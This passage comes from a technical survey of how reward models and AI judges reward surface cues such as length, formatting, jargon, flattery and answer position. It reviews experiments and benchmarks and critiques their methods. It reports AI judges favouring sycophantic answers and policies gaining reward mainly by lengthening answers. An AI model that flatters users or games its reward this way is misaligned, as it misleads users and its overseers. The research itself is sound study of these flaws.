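Moya and colleagues tested the theory on linear models, neural networks and a language model, and generated the labels differently across experiments. One linear experiment used five intended features, five cues and 10,000 pairs, with the data made in three ways. In the simplest, they drew the feature differences directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean. No annotator was involved, so μ did not depend on Σ, and the weights on the cues approached the predicted values. In another version, Bradley-Terry annotators responded to both the cues and the intended features. The learned weights were larger than the formula predicted because the score gaps were too big for the straight-line approximation, but correcting for the curve's shape restored the match.

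In the remaining version, Bradley-Terry annotators ignored the cues, but the cues were correlated with the intended features. This is dataset C with more features, so the optimal weight on the cues is zero. During training, the weight on the cues rose above the prediction, then drifted down, but was still too high when training ended. Moya and colleagues attribute this to large score gaps, but one would expect a rise and fall anyway if the optimum is zero. The first steps of training follow μ, so in dataset C length initially gains half as much weight as correctness. In the linearised dynamics, the weight on length peaks at 0.15, when the weight on correctness is 0.49, and then falls back to zero, so stopping early would again leave some weight on the cue.

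The results of another linear experiment are hard to reconcile with its description. In the listed settings, annotators again judge only by the intended features, and the cues have a correlation of 0.75. The cues changed sign in the test. This would not affect a model with the best weights, yet accuracy levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. A cap on the size of the weights could leave some weight on the cues, but hardly enough to explain that result. The cues probably carried information about the labels that the intended features lacked. This would happen if the experimenters generated the cues from the labels, and the main text describes the cues as correlated with preferences. Such cues would also carry information about the direction of annotators' random errors, so they would keep their weight even with unlimited data.

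In the neural-network experiment, the labels depended on a quality score that the network was not given. Its input was a scrambled mixture of a set of cues and ten intended features, each of which equaled the quality score plus noise. Judging by the listed settings, averaging the ten intended features would give the quality score to within about 0.3, while one of the cues gave it to within about 0.03, so any good predictor would have relied mainly on that cue. The trained network's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the cues agreed with quality than when they opposed it. With the cues reversed, it ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and this did not improve as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs. The experiment shows that a large shift error can persist in a nonlinear network, but a cue more than ten times as precise as the intended features is an extreme case.

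The language-model experiment is the most relevant to the claim that correct labels are not enough. Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. Every label matched a formula that determined the better hotel from price, distance, star rating and amenities. Building age, chain tier, lobby size and several other attributes were not in the formula but correlated almost perfectly with its result.

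The trained model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs from the same source. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. A model that used only those attributes would have got nearly all of the reversed pairs wrong, so this one had learned to use both relevant and irrelevant features.

Noiseless labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, because larger weights always fit them better, so no finite weights are optimal. Nearly every training pair also fits both the intended rule and the cue. As in the previous section, which one the model learns therefore depends largely on which is easier to learn. A single phrase such as "premium chain" is easier to use than a formula with several inputs. All the reported language-model runs used 5,000 ordinary pairs, so only the linear and neural-network experiments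 tested whether more data would help.

### Planted cues under three training methods

To test whether DPO is unusually prone to this problem, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared it with two other methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025). One, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate the preferred answers without using the rejected ones. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from answers individually marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

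The experimenters applied each method to three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used nine training sets, each with a different artificial pattern planted in either 10% or 90% of the data. Some patterns were pure cues, such as a date that appeared in every correct answer and no incorrect one. Others narrowed the data, for example by making "no answer" the preferred response throughout. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on ordinary test questions, first with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

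| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
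| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a document: "no answer" is always preferred | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Following instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

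On the two remaining instruction tasks, no method averaged more than 14%, which is too low to show much.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, because the preference methods did better on arithmetic and supervised fine-tuning did better on questions about documents. But those differences were already present with 10% of the data affected, so they are weak evidence about the effect of cues. The change in score as the affected share rose from 10% to 90% is better evidence. For planted words and dates, that change was under 3 points with every method. The two largest falls were both with supervised fine-tuning, which lost 36 points when the preferred response was always "no answer" and 12 points when the answers came from the last 70% of the text. On the same data, DPO lost 2.5 points in the first case and less than 1 point in the second.

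The results don't establish that DPO ignored the cues. The experimenters measured whether the models' answers were correct. A model that had learned to value dates could add a date to every answer and still be right, so the test could miss a strong value association. DPO also made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three, and its learning rate was about seven times lower. The reported results don't include the models' accuracy before this training, so it is hard to tell whether DPO is robust to the cues or changed the models very little.

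A cue's weight also does not necessarily rise with its frequency. Suppose the only feature is a planted word that appears in just the preferred answer in a share p of the pairs, and in neither answer in the rest. Its mean difference and its average squared difference are then both p, so the linearised weight is 2/β whether p is 10% or 90%. The weight falls only when, in some pairs, the rejected answer contains the word and the preferred one does not. That would happen by chance with a common word such as "in", but not with an unusual token.

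## Behavioural tests for shortcuts

Accuracy on held-out data cannot show whether a scorer rewards correctness or length when the correct answers are nearly always the long ones. To find out, an experimenter has to separate the two. The experimenter can hold the intended feature (correctness) fixed and vary the cue (length), so that any change in the score comes from the cue. The two can also be set against each other, for example by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. A third test is to remove the cue and see whether the system can still do the task. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in wall colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

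Such tests need only a system's outputs, so they also work on models whose internal activations researchers cannot inspect.

### Setting style against correctness

When a picture combines the outline of a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin, standard image networks classify it as an elephant, which shows that texture influences their classifications more than shape does. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar cue-conflict test to reward models, with writing style as the cue and correctness as the intended feature.

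Their benchmark has about 1,300 prompts covering general chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each comes with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both, except for the harmful answers in the safety part. Many older benchmarks took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. For the chat prompts, the experimenters had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, the experimenters generated several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

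They then produced three versions of every answer: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The normal score covers the three in which the styles match, the easy score covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and the hard score covers the three in which the incorrect answer does.

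In one of the hard comparisons, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a longer, wrong sentence above a correct one. It gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly linked Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

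The table gives the accuracy of four of the nearly 40 models tested, along with a hypothetical scorer that looks only at style.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Always picks the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% |

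Skywork had the best average, but Liu and colleagues stress that even this model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. If a scorer ignores correctness, its easy and hard scores should add up to about 100%, because a style preference that helps in one arrangement hurts equally in the reverse arrangement. Skywork's scores add up to 135.6%, which suggests it did not ignore correctness. The 42-point gap between the two scores is a better measure of how strongly style affected it. In mathematics and code, its hard scores were only 28.4% and 30.7%.

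Among the 20 best models, SOLAR had the highest hard score but the lowest easy score. It apparently scores plainer answers higher, which helps whenever the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. A high hard score is therefore a sign of robustness only if the easy score is about equally high. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the reward models in use now.

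RM-Bench also varies both the style of answers and how much information they contain. The short chat answers average 40 tokens (word pieces) and the correct detailed ones average 351 or more, so the short ones must leave out information that some readers would want. The hard comparisons are still fair if the designers have decided that a factual error outweighs any amount of extra detail. But a low score on them could reflect a preference for either padding or information.

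Tests of DPO models should include the reference model, since only changes from it reflect learned preferences. Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models' average accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher, but it fell by 6 to 14 points when the experimenters left out the reference model and used the policy's probabilities alone. The DPO models' advantage is surprising given the earlier finding that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues. However, the averages combine easy, normal and hard comparisons, so they do not isolate the effect of style.

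### Accuracy where the cue points the wrong way

Experimenters can sometimes use existing data instead of writing new answers. These data often contain a few examples in which the cue and the intended feature disagree, and accuracy on those examples can be very different from the average. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 preference pairs as follows.

| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
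|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 950 | 940 | 98.9% |
| Shorter answer is better | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A rule that always picked the longer answer would also score 95%, so the average can't distinguish this model from one that only measures length.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic comments. They then divided the comments into 16 groups by whether the comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned, such as a religion or a race. The model was 92.6% accurate overall but 59.0% accurate in the worst group.

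They also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. The model treated shared words as proof that the second sentence followed. It was over 97% accurate when the second sentence did follow, and between 1% and 10% accurate, depending on the type of pair, when it did not. Its overall accuracy was 52.4%, which on its own looks like guessing.

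Low accuracy in a subgroup may have causes other than a shortcut. Pairs in which the shorter answer is better might simply be harder to judge, so it helps to know how well people do on them. Subgroups are also often small. If a model gets 10 of 50 pairs right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The lowest accuracy among 16 groups will also tend to be low partly by chance. Finally, experimenters can only sort examples by a cue they have already thought of.

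### Scoring the answer without the prompt

A reward model is supposed to judge an answer in light of the prompt. A partial-input test gives the model the answer alone. If it ranks answers in almost the same order as it does with the prompt, it may be rewarding certain features regardless of the prompt.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this test on reward models trained to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. They deleted either the question or part of the solution. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least and preserved the ranking best. They also had a reward model choose among 16 solutions to each problem. Across four sets of problems, its choices were right on average 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it.

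These numbers could not differ much, because the solutions were right 64.4% of the time without any selection. Choosing among only four solutions, the reward model added 1.8 points when it had the question and half that, 0.9 points, when it did not.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly assess coherence and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume. But deleting the question changed the scores less than pairing solutions with the wrong questions or replacing the numbers in a question with random ones. A model that ignored the question would not have reacted to the wrong questions or the random numbers. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question and makes the question's aim clear, so deleting the question removes little information, whereas changing a number creates a contradiction. Changing a number also usually makes a correct solution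 wrong, so even a perfect reward model would change its score.

Swapping the prompt is more informative than deleting it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each answer under its own prompt, three paraphrases of that prompt, a generic instruction and wrong prompts, and measured how far the wrong prompts lowered the scores. The paraphrases are a control because they change the prompt's wording but not its meaning. A large drop under the wrong prompts shows that a model takes the prompt into account. However, the model could still be using the prompt only to check that answers are on topic, and then choosing between on-topic answers by length.

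The size of a score change can also mislead, because only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter. If deleting the prompt lowers every score by 3, the model's preferences don't change. Experimenters therefore need to check rankings as well as scores.

### Counterfactual pairs and rewriting twice

The most direct way to measure a value association is to change one feature of an answer and see how much the reward model's score changes. The original and edited answers form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning that they differ, as nearly as possible, in only that feature. The average score difference across such pairs is the feature's causal effect on the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers does not isolate the effect of length, because the long answers may also be more accurate or better written.

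Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model rewrite existing answers, with an instruction such as "make this longer and change nothing else". But the model changes other things too. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the corrections raise the scores, the experimenter will attribute the rise to the wrong feature.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for this by rewriting the text twice. The first rewrite switches the feature and the second switches it back. The experimenter then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. GPT-4o wrote both, so both are free of typos, and the effect of removing typos cancels out.

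To test the method, they picked a feature that a reward model should not care about, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the initial vowel, but this is actually the penalty for typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the experimenters misspelled more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

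A rewrite's side effects can even reverse the sign of a real association. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for length and subtracts 1 for typos. It scores a long answer with typos at 2.5, a short, clean rewrite at 3, and a long, clean rewrite at 3.5. If the experimenter compares only the original and the short rewrite, length appears to lower the score by 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites shows the true gain of 0.5, because neither has typos.

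Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o added a friendly closing line when it lengthened an answer but not when it shortened one, only the long versions would contain the line, and the method would count its effect as an effect of length. The second is that the side effects add to the score independently of the feature. If typos lowered the score of a long answer more than that of a short one, length would have a different effect in clean text than in the original answers.

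Experimenters can check for side effects by comparing the originals' scores with those of the second rewrites. The two sets should match if the rewriter changed only the feature. They did not match when Reber and colleagues rewrote answers from a widely used preference dataset to change their sentiment. RM-Bench may have a similar problem, since its short answers are GPT-4o's summaries of longer ones.

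For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple averages. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to correct the biases of an earlier one, including its bias towards length. The newer model had improved less on length than the averages indicated, and it may have started to penalise complexity. These results depend on whether the rewriter lengthens an answer with padding or with useful detail.

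### Searching for cues nobody has guessed

All the tests described so far begin with someone's guess about the cue. For single words, researchers can avoid guessing by trying every word in a model's vocabulary, but there is no complete list of patterns like "more than three bullet points". UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) uses language models to generate the guesses.

GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for more than 300 words. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for code that doesn't match its description, and GPT-4o repairs it. The pipeline then merges near-duplicate patterns.

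Next, the pipeline runs the code on every example and looks for patterns that go along with a label. It measures this with the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. If answers with headings win 60 times and lose 40 times, and answers without them win 40 times and lose 60, the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.67, or 2.25. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must pass a significance test that allows for the number of patterns tried. It must then pass again on examples the pipeline had set aside. On the sentence-pair data, 625 proposals became 172 distinct patterns, and the pipeline kept the ten that ranked highest.

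A pattern that predicts the label in the data may not affect a model's decisions, so UNMASK also tests the trained model. It takes examples that contain the pattern but for which the label that usually goes with it is wrong, and checks whether the model gives that label too often. If it does, GPT-4o edits the pattern out of some examples without changing the correct label. The model counts as relying on the pattern if this causes a statistically significant fall of more than 3 percentage points in the probability it gives to the usual label.

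BERT relied on nine of the ten sentence-pair patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. The test did not show that either model relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0. But the test of that pattern had only 27 usable examples, and the measured fall was about 7 points, so it could easily have missed real reliance.

The search can also find features that predict the label for good reasons. In film reviews, words such as "superb" had odds ratios of around 5, but editing them out changed the model's predictions by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rest of the review presumably still conveyed it.

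UNMASK's edits are single rewrites, so they have the flaw that rewriting twice is meant to correct. Many also remove several patterns at once, which can exaggerate each one's effect. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edited texts and found that 94 still had the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. They had no target model here and did not run the later tests. The results therefore show which cues are in the data, but not whether any reward model relies on them.

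| Subset | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information | preferred answers | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | preferred answers | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred answers | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected answers | 6.1 |
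| Factuality | Markdown headings | preferred answers | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected answers | 2.0 |

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but in their full list it belongs to refusals of prompts about personal information. Apologetic language in general has an odds ratio of 25.5. The exact value of 161 probably means little, because 100% of the answers with this pattern were preferred, to the nearest percent. If there were no exceptions, the odds ratio would be infinite, and any finite value would come from an adjustment for the zero count.

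Whether these refusal phrases are spurious is also debatable. Refusing is often the correct response in a safety test, so a refusal phrase may be part of the intended feature, like "superb" in a film review. The apology is more likely to be a spurious cue, because an answer can refuse without apologising.

In the Focus subset, which tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the top ten patterns are non-lexical, meaning they don't depend on particular words. Most of these nine count things such as words, bullet points, colons or bold passages. The remaining pattern is the phrase "In summary,". All ten are more common in rejected answers. The reported figures imply that answers of more than 300 words were rejected 82% of the time, compared with about 42% for shorter answers.

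Ravuru and Srivastava connect the length and formatting patterns in Focus and Ties to biases that other researchers have found in reward models. But those biases usually favour long and heavily formatted answers, which tend to lose in these two subsets. A reward model with the usual bias would do badly on Focus, while one that penalised length could do well without judging whether the answers stayed on topic.

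Some of the patterns are probably accidents of the questions in the set. In Ties, for instance, answers that name a Hogwarts house from Harry Potter are more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 3.6. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. That subset may contain no surface cues, or its cues may be hard to detect with a line of code, as flattery and a confident tone are.

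## The cues that reward models and AI judges reward

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reward surface features more than people do by showing both the same pairs of answers.

The researchers studied five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, and the researchers used the double-rewriting method described earlier to make two versions of each answer, one that exaggerated the feature and one that did not. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored both versions. Three general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as *AI judges*, reading both versions and naming the better one. Three people also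 judged each pair by majority vote.

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and *miscalibration* is the share in which its choice differs from that of the human majority. Skew averaged more than 60% and miscalibration averaged 39.4%, compared with the 50% miscalibration expected from guessing. The results varied widely between features. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's agreement rates, which exclude ties.

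| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 40 of 95 pairs |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 56 of 98 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | less often than people | about 50% | 19 of 85 |

Structure raises the average skew more than any other feature, but people liked lists just as much. The reward models were close to indifferent to jargon while people disliked it, so the gap between them came from the models' failure to penalise it. Even with length, people's dislike of the longer version explains more of the gap than the models' liking for it. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

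Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. If the feature were present in one answer and absent from the other, these values would mean that people chose the answer with the feature 44% of the time and the model chose it 68%. Both judged the same pairs, so differences in the answers can't explain the gap. The correlations don't show where the model's preference came from, and the five features are so different that their average doesn't describe any of them well.

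Some pairs also differed in more than the cue they were meant to test. In the paper's example of a length pair, the longer version also contains more technical language and adds a detail about exercising for 30 minutes a day. For the second rewrite in the structure pairs, the paper prints an instruction for GPT-4o to remove flattery instead of lists. This is probably a copying error, but if the experimenters used that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

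### Human taste and a model's exaggeration of it

People like some of these features, so a reward model that scores them higher may have learned its labels correctly. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

Comparing a model's choices with percentages like these can make it look more biased than it is. Suppose that in every pair, all else equal, 54.4% of people would choose the answer with jargon. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct score gap is ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. A reward model that learns this gap will score the answer with jargon higher every time, so its skew will be 100%, even though its scores imply that only 54.4% of people would prefer that answer. It is fairer to compare the probability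 implied by the scores, σ(gap), with the share of people who chose the answer. Taking a majority of three human votes, as this study did, removes only part of the problem.

This objection does not explain the results for length and jargon. A model that always picks the response people are more likely to prefer will exaggerate a human preference but not reverse it. If most people dislike the longer version, a faithful model should choose it no more often than they do, but these reward models chose it nearly twice as often as people did.

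Disagreement among people also inflates the miscalibration figure. All three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs, and the average rater did not vote with the majority 28% of the time, even though that rater's own vote counted toward it. The average across all five features is 22%. A miscalibration of 39.4% is therefore well above what one would expect from an individual person, but zero is not a realistic target.

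Another possibility is that the people who labelled the training data had different tastes from the people who judged the test pairs. This may explain much of the result on jargon, which the training labels slightly favoured and the later raters strongly opposed. It is less likely to explain the results on length and vagueness, whose correlations with human choices were about the same in both sets. But answers in the training data differ in many ways at once, so a feature that accompanies quality there can gain or lose weight whatever the labellers thought of it, for the reasons given in the section on preference data.

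To properly separate people's taste from a model's exaggeration of it, a study would have the same group of people label both the training data and the test pairs. Each pair would need enough votes to estimate the share of people who prefer each answer, so that this share could be compared with the model's implied probability. A second panel from the same group would show how much disagreement is normal.

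### Rewarding nothing but length

Researchers have worried about length longer than about the other features. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning against a reward model in three settings. WebGPT has questions with human preference labels, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model was told to write a better and a worse answer.

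When WebGPT answers were sorted into groups of similar length, the rise in reward within groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain. The rest came from moving to longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length L, which the experimenters set between 120 and 250 tokens. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the model before preference training. For the last column, they did no preference training and took the longest of eight answers from the original model.

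| Setting | Share of reward gain not due to length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward in all three settings. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than length-only training did, yet they won less often, so the training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. Without that penalty, the win rate of length-only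 training fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The reward models' scores also depended more on length than the labels did. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the correlation between length and score was 0.55 to 0.72. The models had low confidence on most training pairs, and where their confidence was high, their predictions tended to follow length, even when the labels favored the shorter answer. When the experimenters balanced the data so that long and short answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD.

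Later experiments make the length-only result harder to interpret. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) notes in its literature review that other researchers have since replaced reward models with simple text metrics, and even with noisy or random rewards, often with little loss in performance. If a random reward can produce a similar improvement, the success of a length reward does not show that the original reward model had learned only length. The within-group measurements are better evidence on that point.

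Length bias also varies between models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that one, Skywork, lacked the length bias of the other three. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, models trained on the Skywork data chose the longer answer 60% of the time, a fairly weak preference. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting had also reduced earlier estimates of the effect. It is therefore not safe to assume that a reward model today strongly favors length, although one that gives no weight to padding will still rate answers differently from people who dislike it.

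### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues approached the same cues from a different direction. They asked which preference pairs a reward model gets right only if it has seen them in training. A pair that fits the model's general rules should be easy either way, whereas the model has to memorise a pair that breaks them. Their measure, *counterfactual memorisation*, is

average probability given to the preferred answer when the pair was in the training data − the same average when it was not

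Suppose people preferred a short answer, and reward models give it an average probability of 0.9 when trained on that pair and 0.3 when not. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. A pair in which the longer answer won might get 0.97 and 0.90, a score of 0.07. A pair that the models get wrong whether or not they trained on it also scores close to zero, so one also has to look at the two averages separately.

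To estimate these averages for each of two datasets, they trained a reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five, and each user's pairs stayed together. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users, who each time picked the best of four answers from a single model. They then annotated the answers for 84 features, such as length and politeness, and fitted a small network to predict the memorisation scores from these features and information about the users and models. The network accounted for 39% of the variation in the scores on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY.

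The first finding concerns pairs in which users strongly preferred one answer. The reward models did much better on these pairs than on others after training on them, but hardly better when they had not seen them. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a model should apply general rules to easy pairs and save memorisation for hard ones. But these pairs probably weren't easy, since the models should then have done better on them without seeing them. A user's strong preference may also be a personal one that others don't share. For PRISM, the training objective also included the strength of the preference, which could have produced part of the pattern. The pattern still appeared for COMMUNITY, where the objective did not include it, although the experimenters had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had answered.

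The reward models also depended on which language model wrote an answer. On PRISM, the identity of that model was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they must have picked up on differences in style. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking, so the cue is often helpful. It misleads them when a usually weaker model writes the better answer, and they did much worse on such pairs if they had not seen them in training.

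In COMMUNITY, which has only one writer, the users mattered more. The reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, and treat the effect as an artifact of data collection. But because education and recruitment wave overlap so closely, a real difference in taste remains possible.

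On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules, giving higher scores to longer answers, more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. They did well when the preferred answer had these features, but had to memorise the pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. A separate automated search for features in PRISM found that the most heavily memorised pairs often had very brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word.

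These results come from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Verhoeven and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case about 2% of the total. Earlier research suggests that models trained with LoRA memorise less than models whose weights are all trained. But the experiment used three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. A reduced version of the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family gave scores that correlated strongly with the originals and led to the same conclusions, which Verhoeven and colleagues decline to extend to models with more than 10 billion parameters. The estimates are also noisy, because each pair had only five held-out runs. The links to features are associations, since nobody edited the answers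 to see what would change.

### Position and length in AI judges

The order in which an AI judge receives two answers can affect its verdict. Unlike length or structure, position can't be part of an answer's quality. Swapping the answers tests for this effect without changing their text, whereas rewriting an answer to vary its length or structure can change other things too.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so one with no position bias would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Newer and larger models tended to do better, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which was off by 1.3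 points.

The two most biased judges were also among the most consistent, with a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again. Engineers who check a judge only by rerunning it on the same pairs would have trusted them. The measure used here can also miss order effects, because the average is still 50% if order decides every close call but favors the first answer in half of them and the second in the other half.

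One model's position bias can differ widely between tasks. *Reliability without Validity* used general chat questions and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries in both orders, and its verdicts were inconsistent in 908 cases. It chose the second position both times in 794 of these and the first position both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second position on that task, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Differences in how close the answers were in quality may explain part of this. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that position matters most when the two answers are of similar quality.

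Norman and colleagues also report that length hardly affected their judges. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This correlation does not control for quality, and the values are suspiciously small. With about 2,400 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction. Some step in the calculation, such as pooling the two orders, may have cancelled a real association.

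### Self-preference

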